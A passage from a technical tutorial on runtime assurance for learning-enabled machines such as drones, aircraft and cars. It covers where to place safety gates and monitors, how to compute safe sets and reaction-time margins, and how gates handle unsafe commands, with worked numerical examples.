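| Fallback needed | Another sensor or a cautious assumption | Last approved plan | Brake, hover or circle | Complete flight controller, or a way to end the flight |

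The motion command is often a good compromise. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory where outside users submit programs that drive small wheeled robots around a 12-by-14-foot arena. The operators cannot verify every program, so they treat each one as a black box and run a gate that adjusts its commands just enough to prevent collisions. In the simple planning model, a robot's velocity is whatever the program commands, which lets the engineers compute the safe sets in advance. A gate on wheel torques would need a model of how each robot accelerates. The simple model is valid only if the software below the gate makes the robots follow the commanded velocities closely.

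Engineers can also put a reference governor before the main controller to change the controller's goal. On the drone, it could replace the waypoint beyond the fence with one just inside. Hobbs and colleagues do not count reference governors as runtime assurance, because governors do not change the command between the controller and the machine. A governor is useful if a trustworthy controller receives dangerous goals, but it offers little protection if the controller is faulty.

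### For and against the actuation boundary

Because every software command crosses the actuation boundary, a gate there can catch faults from any upstream component, including unforeseen ones. A gate on the plan protects the machine only if guidance and motor control carry out the approved plan correctly. In general, everything between the gate and the actuator has to be as trustworthy as the gate.

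For some learned components, the gate has to go at the final command. The neural network on the delivery drone outputs only thrust values, so there is no plan or velocity that a gate could check earlier.

One objection is that a series of commands can do harm even though each is within its limits. *Initial Investigations Into Alternate Certification Approaches Using Run-Time Assurance* (Skoog and Hook, 2019), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives an example. The test aircraft, a 1979 Cessna R182, has a certified autopilot that can hold a commanded rate of climb but has no airspeed information. If the engine power is too low for the climb, the autopilot raises the nose to keep climbing, and the aircraft slows and may stall. This can happen without any elevator movement going out of range. A gate at the elevator can prevent the stall only if its monitor also receives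 the airspeed.

Acting at the boundary also wastes warning time. Suppose a planner sets a waypoint beyond a fence three kilometres away. A plan check can reject it more than three minutes before a drone flying at 15 metres per second would reach the fence. A gate at the motors stops the drone only when it is just short of the fence, leaving it hovering with less battery for the flight home. If the motors receive 400 commands a second, the gate also has only 2.5 milliseconds to check each one.

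These are good reasons to add checks upstream, but a plan check cannot replace the gate at the boundary, because a plan check misses every fault that arises below it. Engineers can safely move the gate up only as far as they can assure the software below it. If they can assure the flight controller, they can put the gate at the motion command and use a much simpler fallback. Otherwise, the gate has to stay at the boundary, and adding a plan check will reduce how often the gate has to intervene.

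### Closing the other routes to the actuator

A gate protects an actuator only if every command passes through it. The ASTM standard requires that the gate take instructions only from the monitor, that its output come only from the function the monitor has selected, and that there be exactly one source of output at all times. If a machine contains several runtime assurance systems, no two may compete to supply the same output. But the standard does not cover the integration of hardware and software, so engineers have to find the physical routes that commands can take to each actuator. They can do this by tracing every wire and message that reaches the actuator back to its source.

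Maintenance ports are a common way for commands to bypass the gate. A technician may need to run a single motor on the bench, and the port used for this often connects directly to the motor electronics. If the port still works in flight, any software or radio link that can reach it can also run the motor. Engineers can move the port upstream of the gate, or fit a physical interlock that disables it before take-off.

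A second data bus can also let commands bypass the gate. Designers add one so that a broken cable does not cut off the actuators. If the gate controls only one bus, a faulty component can still send commands over the other. Either each bus needs its own gate, or a single gate has to sit at the actuator, after the two buses meet.

Manual modes are harder to judge because the ASTM standard allows a person to be either the complex function or the recovery function. In the standard's ground-collision example, the pilot is the unassured function, since even a licensed pilot may become disoriented or lose consciousness. The pilot's commands must therefore pass through the gate. In the light-aircraft study, the pilot is the recovery function, and the gate must never block the pilot's controls. A switch that turns off runtime assurance is also a bypass, so engineers have to decide who may use it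 and when.

A gate can also fail because it depends on the component it is meant to stop. For the Cessna, Skoog and Hook suggest a relay that closes the same circuit as the disconnect button on the pilot's control yoke. This works only if the autopilot responds to the circuit, which nobody has proved for an uncertified autopilot. They therefore leave open whether the FAA would accept the design. A relay that cut the autopilot's power instead would prevent it from interfering with the pilot, but the autopilot would take longer to re-engage.

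The planned test aircraft would carry two autopilots, one certified and one experimental. A selector switch would power only one at a time. The relay would disconnect whichever was in use, because a relay wired to only one autopilot would let the other bypass it.

### Watching the machine or watching the function

Nagarajan and colleagues describe two main variants of the ASTM design, in which the monitor watches either the larger system's behavior or the complex function directly. For the second variant, in the published standard, the function's output first passes through an input manager, a trusted part that checks data before the other trusted parts use it. The drafters were still debating this step when Nagarajan and colleagues wrote.

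A monitor that watches the larger system needs no definition of correct behaviour for the complex function. It stays valid after retraining and reacts to dangers from other causes, such as a gust of wind. But it can act only once the fault has begun to affect the machine. A monitor that watches the function itself can give an earlier warning, if engineers can tell a bad output from one that is merely unusual.

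The cargo aircraft in the German Aerospace Center's Automated Low Altitude Air Delivery (ALAADy) project is an example of monitoring the larger system. The project studied whether an unmanned aircraft could carry freight over unpopulated land, where a crash would put few people at risk. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor enforces a geofence. If the aircraft crosses it, the runtime assurance system ends the flight so that the aircraft cannot reach a populated area. The monitor does not have to examine the flight software. Limits on height, speed or flight time could work the same way.

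The fence protects people on the ground, so this fallback does not have to save the aircraft and is much simpler than a recovery function that has to bring it home. But because the fallback acts only after the aircraft crosses the fence, the fence must be far enough from the nearest houses for the aircraft to come down before reaching them.

The standard includes an example, contributed by FAA software specialist Mike Vukas, of a machine-learning autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the runtime assurance system switches to a recovery function. As a second fallback, the pilot can disengage the autopilot or take the yoke. Limits on the manoeuvre itself stay valid however much the autopilot learns, whereas a monitor that compared the autopilot's outputs with those of an earlier version would soon be out of date.

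In another of the standard's examples, a person does the monitoring as well. Suresh Kannan of Nodein Autonomy described an experimental aircraft whose neural network learns how the real aircraft differs from the model engineers used to design the controller. A safety pilot takes over if something goes wrong. Nagarajan and colleagues call this the prevailing practice in flight-test programmes for autonomous vehicles. This arrangement suits tests in which the pilot can watch the aircraft, but it helps little in designing an automatic monitor, because nobody has to write down what the pilot looks for.

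#### The engine study

Wong and colleagues monitored both the machine and the function in their jet-engine simulations, so their results allow a direct comparison. The monitor checked the engine's physical limits and its stall margins, which measure how close a compressor is to a breakdown in its airflow. It monitored the function by checking the residuals, the differences between the sensors' measurements and the estimator's values.

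In one simulated cruise, the researchers introduced an error of −500 revolutions per minute in the fan-speed sensor at second 12 and increased the throttle from second 15 to second 20. When the monitor checked only the engine limits, it did not switch to the conventional controller until second 16 or 17, when the estimated stall margin fell below its limit. At about second 18 all values were back within their limits, so the monitor returned control to the advanced controller, but about a second later it had to switch again. The switching continued for most of the run and made the fan speed oscillate. When the monitor also checked the residuals, it detected the fault earlier and returned control only twice.

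The residual check also caused nuisance activations. In one simulated take-off, the monitor switched away from the advanced controller twice before the researchers introduced any error.

The stall-margin check was less independent than it seems because the monitor used the estimator's value for the margin. Its switches therefore did not always match the moments when the true margin crossed the limit. A monitor that gets its data from the complex function is not really monitoring the larger system, even if it checks a property of the engine.

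The engine also had an older safeguard close to the actuator, a limiter that overrode the fuel flow when the engine reached a limit. Wong and colleagues set the monitor's limits tighter than the limiter's so that the monitor would act first. In another cruise simulation, they reversed a sign in the estimator and left runtime assurance off. The limiter switched between its lowest and highest permitted fuel flow nearly every 10 seconds. It overrode the fuel commands at the boundary but left the faulty controller in charge. With runtime assurance on, the monitor switched to the conventional controller, which stayed in control for the rest of the run.

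#### The light-aircraft study

Skoog and Hook wanted to put cheap autopilots in old aircraft. Installing even a simple two-axis autopilot in a Cessna 182 cost $20,000 to $25,000, and the autopilot could be worth more than the aircraft. Loss of control caused more than 40 percent of fatal accidents in small aircraft, and an FAA committee estimated that autopilots would halve such accidents at night and in cloud. Skoog and Hook proposed combining an uncertified autopilot with a certified monitor and using the pilot as the recovery function.

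The team first tried the idea on a small unmanned aircraft by giving its autopilot position data they knew was unreliable. The monitor compared each position with the previous one and switched control to a human pilot if the change was too large. It observed the autopilot's input but intervened at its output. The switch worked, but it happened several times in every flight, and sometimes nobody was sure who was flying. The team concluded that a handover to a pilot needs an immediate and forceful alert.

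For the Cessna, the report proposes two versions of an "autopilot integrity monitor". The first version only disconnects the autopilot. It mainly monitors the larger system, and the proposed limits include a minimum speed of 80 knots with the flaps up and a maximum bank of 30 degrees. It would also disconnect the autopilot if the aircraft's acceleration would take it past a speed limit in less than five seconds. It might also respond when the aircraft drifts from its intended course or height, but it would then need data on what the autopilot was set to do.

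Even simple limits could be difficult to set without data on flap position. The proposed minimum speed falls to 60 knots when the flaps are fully extended, but most light aircraft cannot report flap position electronically, so the monitor cannot adjust its limit to match. With a fixed limit of 80 knots, it would disconnect the autopilot during a normal slow approach, and with a fixed limit of 60 knots, it would act too late when the flaps are up. The report therefore calls for separate versions of the logic for aircraft with and without flap-position data.

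The second version would try to correct the problem before disconnecting the autopilot, by changing the autopilot's input commands. Like a reference governor, it has the weakness that a faulty autopilot may not follow the corrected command, so it keeps the first version's disconnect relay. The report recommends starting with the simpler first version, since the extra benefit of the second may not justify its cost and complexity.

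In later NASA tests with small drones, the trusted runtime assurance software also ran independently of the unassured autopilot (Ancel, 2024). The software could carry out a contingency action automatically, or a pilot could intervene.

### A procedure for choosing

Engineers can work through the choice in the following order, illustrated here with a drone that inspects a steel bridge. The drone uses learned planning and guidance with a conventional flight controller that is already assured.

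1. Write down the harm to prevent and the measurement that shows it coming. The drone must not hit the bridge, so the measurement is its distance from the steel.

2. Name the safe condition and check that the drone can reach it from everywhere it will work. The drone can hover, and when its battery is low it can land below the bridge. If there is water below, it needs another landing place within reach, or it must not fly there.

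3. Trace each actuator back to every source of commands and find the last component that nobody has assured. The gate has to come after it. On this drone that component is guidance, so the gate can go at the motion command or at the motors.

4. Of the places that remain, choose the one with the simplest fallback that engineers can trust. At the motion command, the fallback only has to order a stop. If another route joins further down, such as a manual mode that sends commands straight to the motors, either the gate or the route has to move.

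5. Start with a monitor that watches the larger system, and calculate how much time it leaves. At 4 metres per second, with braking at 2 metres per second squared, the drone needs 4 metres to stop. If its sensor detects steel at 10 metres, the monitor and the gate have 6 metres, or 1.5 seconds, in which to act. If it detects thin cables only at 5 metres, they have a quarter of a second.

6. If that is too short, slow the machine down or observe something earlier. At 3 metres per second the drone needs only 2.25 metres to stop, which leaves about 0.9 seconds even for the cables. A check of the planned path against a map of the bridge would give more warning, but only for the parts of the bridge that are on the map.

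7. Try to move each actuator by every route except through the gate, with the machine secured. Repeat the trace and this test whenever someone adds a port, a mode or a component.

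## Setting the point at which the monitor intervenes

Once engineers have placed the monitor and the gate, they need an exact condition for the monitor to test in every cycle. That condition must fail before the safety rule does, because a monitor that tests whether a car has hit a wall triggers only after the collision. Clark and colleagues therefore distinguish the assurance property, which the whole system must satisfy, from the monitoring property, which the monitor checks. Ordinary runtime verification uses one property for both purposes. In runtime assurance, the monitoring property must fail early enough for the recovery function to preserve the assurance property, but only when a violation is imminent.

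A monitor cannot check some assurance properties directly. Stability, for example, concerns the machine's future behavior, but a monitor has only past and present measurements. Engineers have to substitute something they can calculate from the current state, such as a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that keeps falling as the machine settles.

In 2013, Clark and colleagues knew of no general technique for converting an assurance property into a monitoring property. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) still states that engineers must design the switching rule for each use case. For rules about position and speed, however, control theory has a well-developed method based on the safe set.

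### The safe set in symbols

Hobbs and colleagues write each safety rule as a function φ(x) of the machine's state x. The function is zero or positive as long as the machine obeys the rule. For two aircraft that must stay 30 metres apart, φ is the distance between them minus 30. If there are M rules, the constraint set C_A is

C_A = { x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i from 1 to M }

The safe set C_S is a part of C_A that the machine never leaves under a given control law. Mathematicians call such a set forward invariant:

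if x(t₀) is in C_S, then x(t) is in C_S for all t ≥ t₀

Here t₀ is the starting time and x(t) is the state at time t. The viability kernel is the largest safe set that any permissible control law could achieve. No recovery function can keep the machine safe if its state is outside this set.

Hobbs and colleagues calculate this set for a spacecraft that moves in a straight line towards an object. The model is a double integrator, so called because integrating the acceleration twice gives the position:

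ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = u

The dot means rate of change. The position x₁ is zero at the object and negative in front of it, and the velocity x₂ is positive when the spacecraft is approaching. The command u is the acceleration, which the thrusters limit to between −1 and 1. The only rule is that the spacecraft must not pass the object, so φ(x) = −x₁.

Under full braking (u = −1), a spacecraft with speed x₂ travels x₂²/2 before it stops. That distance must not exceed the distance left, −x₁. Doubling both sides and rearranging gives the condition for an approaching spacecraft:

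h(x) = −2x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0

If the spacecraft is at rest or moving away, h(x) is −x₁. At a distance of 8 units, the highest safe approach speed is 4, where h = 16 − 16 = 0. At a speed of 5, h is −9 and a collision is inevitable, although the spacecraft has not yet broken the rule.

Engineers can confirm that the set is forward invariant without simulating every path. Under mild smoothness conditions, Nagumo's theorem lets them do this by checking that h does not decrease at any state on the boundary, where h = 0. For the approaching spacecraft, h changes at the rate −2x₂(1 + u). Under full braking the rate is zero, so h stays constant and cannot fall below zero. Under any weaker braking h falls, and a spacecraft on the boundary leaves the safe set.

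### Allowing for the reaction time

A monitor that intervened only when h reached zero would be too late, because the recovery function doesn't take over instantly. Computation and communication cause a delay, which Clark and colleagues call the reaction time, T. The learned controller still controls the system during this delay.

They define two sets. X_B contains the states from which the recovery function can bring the machine to a safe condition, without breaking a rule on the way, and then keep it there. X_A(x, T) contains every state that the machine could reach from its current state x within the time T under the advanced controller. That controller may stay in charge as long as

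X_A(x, T) ⊂ X_B

The symbol ⊂ means that every state in the first set is also in the second. If any reachable state lies outside X_B, the monitor must switch.

For example, a car is travelling at v = 20 metres per second with an obstacle 50 metres ahead. The recovery function brakes at b = 5 metres per second squared. The learned controller can accelerate at up to a = 3 metres per second squared, so in the worst case it does so until the brakes act. The car then needs a distance of

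vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b

The first two terms are the distance it covers during the delay. The last term is the braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then.

| Reaction time | Distance covered during the delay | Speed when the brakes act | Braking distance | Total | Verdict at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 4.06 m | 20.6 m/s | 42.44 m | 46.5 m | continue |
| 0.3 s | 6.14 m | 20.9 m/s | 43.68 m | 49.8 m | continue |
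| 0.4 s | 8.24 m | 21.2 m/s | 44.94 m | 53.2 m | switch |

The speed, the brakes and the obstacle are the same in all three rows, so only the delay determines whether the car stops in time. The limit is about 0.305 seconds, so engineers have to measure T on the actual hardware. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car stops only 18 centimetres short of the obstacle, and a small error in the measured distance could exceed that margin.

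Whether the monitor should intervene also depends on what the engineers assume about the learned controller. If they assumed that it would hold its speed during a delay of 0.4 seconds, they would calculate that the car needs 48 metres to stop and wrongly let the controller continue. Clark and colleagues therefore list a model of the advanced controller, or a simplified abstraction of it, among the things needed to calculate X_A. There may be no trustworthy model of a neural network's commands, but the engine's limits bound the car's acceleration whatever the network does. If a trusted limiter imposed a tighter bound of 1 metre per second squared, the car would need 49.7 metres with the same delay, and the network could keep control.

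The gate can also narrow X_A by holding back each command until the monitor has checked it. In what Hobbs and colleagues call a probe step, the monitor predicts the state that command would lead to and tests only that state. If the network's next command is to coast for 0.4 seconds, the car needs 48 metres and the command passes, but a command to accelerate fully for the same time fails.

Clark and colleagues add that the monitor should also switch when it detects a fault in the advanced controller, even if the state is still safe. They also describe a third controller, a "steering control", which can enlarge the region from which recovery is possible. This controller has to bring the machine into X_B and hold it there for at least the reaction time, so that the recovery function can take over. On a drone whose hover controller works only at small tilt angles, the steering control could be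 a simple routine that levels the drone first. The monitor could then let the network tilt the drone further before intervening.

### Computing the set in advance or simulating the recovery

Engineers can give the monitor the safe set in explicit or implicit form. In the explicit form, they derive a formula such as h(x) before deployment, and the monitor evaluates it in each cycle. In the implicit form, the monitor simulates the recovery from the state in question to see whether it would succeed, instead of evaluating a formula for the set.

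#### Explicit sets

An explicit check takes very little computing in operation. To start the recovery before the boundary, the monitor switches when

h(x) ≤ ε

where ε is a small positive margin. Hobbs and colleagues' tutorial prints this inequality the wrong way round, as h(x) ≥ ε. An engineer who copied it would switch the recovery function on deep inside the safe set and off near the edge, where the machine needs it. The tutorial's switching condition for the implicit form has the same reversal.

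The reaction time determines how large ε must be. For the car, the spacecraft's formula becomes h = 2bd − v², where d is the distance to the obstacle. At 20 metres per second, 0.4 seconds of full acceleration lowers h by 132, so ε has to be at least 132. At 10 metres per second, the same acceleration lowers h by only 68. If the engineers keep ε at 132 for all speeds, the monitor triggers 23.2 metres from the obstacle at the lower speed, although 16.8 metres would be enough. Varying ε with speed avoids this early intervention.

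The hard part is finding h. One option is a barrier certificate, a function that separates the possible starting states from the unsafe ones. In Clark and colleagues' version, the function is zero or negative at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never increases along any path the machine can take. No path from a starting state can therefore reach an unsafe one, and engineers can show this without calculating each path. If polynomials describe the machine's motion and the sets of starting and unsafe states, software can search for such a function automatically, though Hobbs and colleagues rate the computation required as moderate to high.

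Sets that engineers find in this way are often smaller than they could be. In one of Hobbs and colleagues' examples, a mass must keep both its position and its velocity between −1 and 1, so the constraint set is a square. A Lyapunov function yields an ellipse inside the square, and the mass never leaves this ellipse under its recovery law. The ellipse covers about 69 percent of the square, while the viability kernel covers about 92 percent if the mass can accelerate at up to 1 in either direction. A monitor that used the ellipse as its safe set would override the learned controller in many states from which the mass could still recover.

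#### Implicit sets

For an implicit check, engineers need a recovery function and a backup set C_b, a small region in which the machine can safely remain, such as a hover in clear air. If r(t) is the state after the recovery function has been in control for t seconds, starting from x, then x is safe when

φ(r(t)) ≥ 0 for all t from 0 to H, and r(H) is in C_b

In each cycle, the monitor predicts the state that the network's command would lead to and simulates the recovery from there for a time H, called the horizon. It passes the command only if the simulated path obeys every rule and ends in the backup set. A simulation of a few seconds can show that the machine can stay safe indefinitely, because the machine can remain in the backup set once it arrives.

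Hobbs and colleagues ran both forms on the double integrator. The spacecraft started at rest, 1.75 units from the object. Its controller always commanded full acceleration, and the monitor checked ten times a second. The ideal moment to brake is halfway, at a speed of about 1.3. The two forms behaved almost identically, even though the implicit monitor had no formula for the boundary. But this system has only two state variables and an exact model, and the two forms differ mainly when a system has more state variables and an inexact model.

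The implicit form is better suited to systems with more variables, because simulating one path remains practical when calculating the whole set does not. It also adapts more easily to change. If the drone picks up a heavier parcel, engineers have to recalculate an explicit set, but they only have to update the mass in an implicit monitor.

Model error affects both forms, but a long simulation is particularly sensitive to it. If a car's brakes deliver 4.5 metres per second squared instead of the 5 in the model, the predicted stopping distance is 1.1 metres too short from 10 metres per second and 4.4 metres too short from 20, where the stop takes twice as long.

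A simulation also checks the system only at separate moments. At 21 metres per second with a step of 0.1 seconds, the simulated car moves 2.1 metres between checks and could pass through a wall one metre thick without the check detecting it. Hobbs and colleagues suggest shorter steps, or a stricter rule that accounts for what may happen between checks.

Many designs combine the two forms. Engineers calculate the largest backup set they can before deployment, and the monitor simulates only the path into it. A larger set shortens the simulation, which saves computing time and limits how much error builds up.

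### Allowing for disturbances

A single simulated path assumes that the brakes grip as expected and the wind does not change. To drop that assumption, Hobbs and colleagues add a term to the equation of motion:

ẋ = f(x) + g₁(x)u + g₂(x)w

The function f describes how the machine moves without any command, and g₁ describes the effect of the command u. The disturbance w stands for gusts, slippery roads and errors in the model, and g₂ describes its effect. Engineers set limits on w but need not assign probabilities to its values. The safe set must be forward invariant for every disturbance within those limits.

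Suppose the car's brakes can slow it at 4 to 6 metres per second squared, depending on the road. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the car may need 57.1 metres to stop on a poor road but 39.4 metres on a good one. The monitor has to use the larger figure, so on a good road it intervenes almost 18 metres earlier than necessary. If the road is icier than the engineers allowed for, the guarantee no longer holds.

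In an implicit check, the disturbance turns the simulated path into a widening tube of possible states. The tube's exact shape is usually too difficult to calculate, so engineers enclose it in simple shapes such as boxes. For a suitable class of systems, Hobbs and colleagues describe a shortcut that needs only one simulation, of a system with twice as many variables. These variables track the lowest and highest values that each original variable could have, which define a box containing every possible state.

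Boxes overestimate the reachable states, which is safe, but they tend to grow too fast. If the software encloses the previous box in a new one at every step, the excess accumulates. Clark and colleagues call this the wrapping effect and warn that it makes later results increasingly useless. A monitor using such a box would reject commands because of states the machine could never reach.

### Calculating safe sets for larger systems

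The most general way to calculate an explicit set is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives a compact definition for a machine that moves in discrete time steps. Written with the φ used above, it is

V(x) = max over all control laws of ( min over all times of φ )

For each control law, the minimum is the worst safety margin on the path that starts at x. V(x) is the best of these worst margins. If it is zero or positive, some control law can keep the machine safe, so x is in the viability kernel. The function also satisfies

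V(x) = min { φ(x), max over u of V(next state) }

In this equation, the margin from x is the smaller of the current margin and the best margin available from the next state. Software can start from φ and apply the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. The command that maximises V at the next state is the best recovery command.

The usual software stores V on a grid that covers every combination of state variables. With 100 values per variable, the double integrator needs 10,000 grid points. A drone with twelve variables (three each for position, velocity, tilt and rate of turn) would need 10²⁴, more than any computer can store. In 2013 Clark and colleagues reported that engineers had used one such toolbox mainly for systems with two to four variables. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) puts the practical limit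 for accurate grid solutions at just under six variables.

Linear systems are easier because software can represent sets of their states as compact shapes called zonotopes and move them forward in time with little computation. Clark and colleagues mention that SpaceEx, a tool for piecewise-linear systems, had handled more than 100 continuous variables. But it used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so even its results were not formal proofs.

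For larger nonlinear systems, researchers now train a neural network to approximate V. The best-known method, DeepReach, trains the network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at randomly chosen states, working backwards in time from the end of the horizon. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) builds on DeepReach but notes that it needs a lot of data and has particular trouble with systems that combine many variables with complex dynamics and constraints. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) presents a method that does not need the gradients of V that DeepReach's equation requires. It reports accurate results on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions and also applies the method to a small racing car whose controller receives more than 16,000 input values.

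These results let researchers attempt larger problems, but accuracy on benchmarks is weaker than a guarantee. A monitor that uses a learned V relies on a learned component, which runtime assurance was supposed to avoid. Average accuracy can also hide the errors that change the monitor's decision, which occur at the boundary of the safe set rather than deep inside it. In a two-rocket example, *HJ-Gauss* (2026), which estimates V by random sampling, finds the largest errors near the boundary, where V changes most steeply.

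One remedy is to check the learned function during operation. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) does this for neural certificates, which are networks trained to serve as barrier functions. Verifying such a network before deployment means proving that it meets the certificate conditions across the state space. The dynamic method checks those conditions in real time, over a limited horizon ahead of the machine's current state. This is a smaller problem, but the computer must solve it repeatedly while the machine moves, and the monitor needs a safe response for when the check fails or finishes late.

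Another approach is to calculate the reachable states on board. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes real-time reachability as a concrete basis for Simplex switching because it analyses the machine's future behaviour within the available computing time. One system in the paper, RusTReach, combines it with a learned navigation policy and symbolic planning. Real-time reachability is the more conservative choice for a monitor that engineers have to certify, because the monitor's decisions depend on a model of the machine and a calculation that they can inspect.

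### Rules about the order of events

Some safety rules concern a sequence of events. A delivery drone, for example, must not release its parcel until it has confirmed that the ground below is clear. The monitor cannot determine from the drone's position and speed alone whether to let the latch open, so it must also keep a record of earlier events.

*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) uses a finite-state monitor, which software can generate from a rule written in linear temporal logic. The monitor stores one of a small number of states and updates it after each event, so it doesn't have to reread the event history. Its output is "true" if no later events could break the rule, "false" if no later events could satisfy it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. A sequence of events that makes the output "false" is called a bad prefix, such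 as "latch opens" before "ground confirmed clear" on the drone.

The method covers only rules for which every violation starts with a bad prefix. It excludes a requirement to reach a goal "eventually", so the rover's rule needed a deadline.

A system that waits for the monitor to output "false" intervenes too late, as does one that tests for the collision itself. Abate and colleagues therefore combine the machine's state x with the monitor's memory state q and define a high-assurance region of pairs (x, q) from which the backup controller can obey the rule forever.

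At each time step, one mechanism gets the next several commands from the main controller and simulates the machine and the monitor together. If the simulated path returns to the high-assurance region without a violation, the mechanism applies the first command and stores the rest. If not, it runs the previously stored sequence and then switches to the backup controller. When disturbances are possible, the main controller supplies control laws instead of fixed commands, and the mechanism checks every state that could result.

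They tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, with a rule taken from the film *Back to the Future*: when the car passes a clock tower, it must be travelling faster than 2 metres per second. The tower was 2.54 metres from the start. The backup controller could brake safely to a stop before the tower from any state with

v ≤ 1.66 − 0.69x

where x is the distance from the start in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. The highest speed in this region is 1.66 metres per second, so a car that stayed in it could never pass the tower fast enough. To complete the mission, it had to go beyond the point at which it could still stop.

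A human driver controlled the car by radio, and the mechanism delayed the commands by 250 milliseconds so that it could examine them as a sequence. The driver first sent commands that would take the car past the tower fast enough, so the mechanism let the car leave the braking region. The driver then sent commands that might have taken the car past the tower too slowly. The mechanism carried out the stored sequence instead, and the car passed at sufficient speed. Braking at that point would have been wrong because the car was no longer guaranteed to stop in time.

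The formula in the paper needs a small correction to use the weaker form of "until". As written, the car must not pass the tower "until" it passes at speed. In standard temporal logic, that also requires the car to pass eventually, so a car that brakes to a stop violates the formula. The design works with the weaker form, which lets the car either pass fast enough or not pass at all.

### Missed dangers and nuisance activations

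Every margin in these calculations makes the monitor intervene earlier. This reduces the risk of a missed danger but adds nuisance activations, in which the monitor intervenes although the learned controller would have stayed safe. Some of these are unavoidable under the reaction-time rule, because the monitor must allow for the network accelerating towards the obstacle even when the network would have braked.

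The acceptable balance between false alarms and missed interventions depends on the consequences of each. Hobbs and colleagues compare lift doors with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has flown on F-16 fighters since 2014 and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. If lift doors reopen for no reason, passengers lose a few seconds and can take the stairs, so designers can accept many false alarms to avoid closing the doors on someone. An unnecessary pull-up interrupts a fighter's mission, and one pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Auto GCAS's designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions".

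To define a nuisance activation for Auto GCAS, researchers needed to know when a competent pilot would act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they were no longer comfortable. The researchers measured the time available, which is zero if the recovery would just scrape the ground. Based on the results, they classed an activation as nuisance-free if less than 1.5 seconds were available, because an aware pilot would already have pulled up.

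The same reasoning applies to the car with a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, whose monitor triggers 53.2 metres from an obstacle at 20 metres per second. A learned controller might aim to stop two metres short of the obstacle. If it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it starts braking 102 metres away and never triggers the monitor. If it brakes at 4.5 metres per second squared, it starts only 46.4 metres away, so the monitor would override it at every such stop, even if the controller never made a mistake.

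In the second case, no threshold avoids both kinds of error. Engineers can shorten the reaction time, limit how hard the controller can accelerate, or retrain it to brake earlier. They can also enlarge the safe set by adding recovery functions. Some Auto GCAS designs for small drones and cargo aircraft have three or more escape manoeuvres. A common approach is to wait until only one would still work and then use it.

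False alarms also add up quickly because the monitor checks so often. At ten checks a second, a monitor that raises one false alarm per million checks interrupts the machine about once every 28 hours. To compare designs, Hobbs and colleagues suggest recording how long the recovery function is in control, how much it changes the commands, how close to the limit it intervenes, and how large a safe set it leaves.

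The right margin may also change during a mission. For low flying, pilots can switch Auto GCAS from its normal setting to a "min" setting, which has smaller buffers and gives less protection. The system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when flying close to the ground or another aircraft is intentional or a sudden pull-up could cause an accident. Engineers therefore have to specify when the monitor must stay inactive as precisely as when it must trigger, because an error in either condition can leave the machine unprotected.

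## Choosing what the gate does to an unsafe command

When the monitor finds a command unsafe, the gate still has to send something to the actuators. It can clamp the command to a permitted range, reject it, switch to a recovery function, or change the command just enough to make it safe.

These options have very different effects on the spacecraft that approaches an object in a straight line. Suppose it is 2 units away (x₁ = −2) and closing at a speed of 1.5 (x₂ = 1.5). Its thrusters can produce any acceleration from −1 to 1, and its learned controller commands +0.5. Under full braking it could stop in 1.125 units, so it is still in the safe set, with h = 4 − 2.25 = 1.75.

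### Clamping and rejecting

A clamp that limits commands to between −1 and 1 passes +0.5 unchanged. If the controller keeps sending that command, the spacecraft hits the object about 1.1 seconds later at a speed of 2.1. A narrower range does not solve the problem, because only full braking is safe on the boundary of the safe set. A fixed range that was safe in every state would therefore contain only −1.

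Clamping is still useful because the other methods work only if the actuators can carry out whatever the gate sends. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish hard clamps, which leave permitted commands unchanged, from smooth ones such as tanh(u), which turns +0.5 into +0.46. Engineers accept this small distortion when later calculations need the derivative of the command, because a hard clamp has no derivative at its limits.

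Rejecting a command works well if doing nothing is safe. When a delivery drone's gate rejects a command to release the parcel, the latch stays shut. Doing nothing isn't safe for the moving spacecraft. If the gate repeats the last command it accepted, the thrusters may keep accelerating the spacecraft towards the object. If the gate sends zero, the spacecraft coasts into the object after 1.3 seconds. The gate needs a safe command instead, so in practice it has to switch to another source of commands.

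### Switching to a recovery function

A Simplex gate predicts where each command would take the machine by the next check. With ten checks a second, the gate passes a spacecraft's +0.5 command three times. A fourth +0.5 would take the spacecraft out of the safe set, so the gate sends −1 instead. At that point, the spacecraft is 1.53 units away and moving at 1.65.

This check takes little computation and is enough as long as the recovery function can keep the machine in the safe set. But the acceleration jumps from +0.5 to −1 in a single cycle. Hobbs and colleagues warn that abrupt changes can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment on board and make passengers uncomfortable, as in a car that can intervene only by braking at full force.

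### Changing the command as little as possible

An active set invariance filter (ASIF) avoids the jump by looking for the admissible command closest to the one the controller wanted. It minimises

‖u − u_des‖²

over all commands u that the actuators can carry out, subject to a barrier condition:

ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here u_des is the desired command and ḣ is the rate at which h would change under u. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The condition lets h fall quickly far inside the safe set but only slowly near the boundary. On the boundary, it does not let h fall at all, as Nagumo's theorem requires.

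For the approaching spacecraft, with α as a constant multiplier, the condition is

−2x₂(1 + u) + αh ≥ 0

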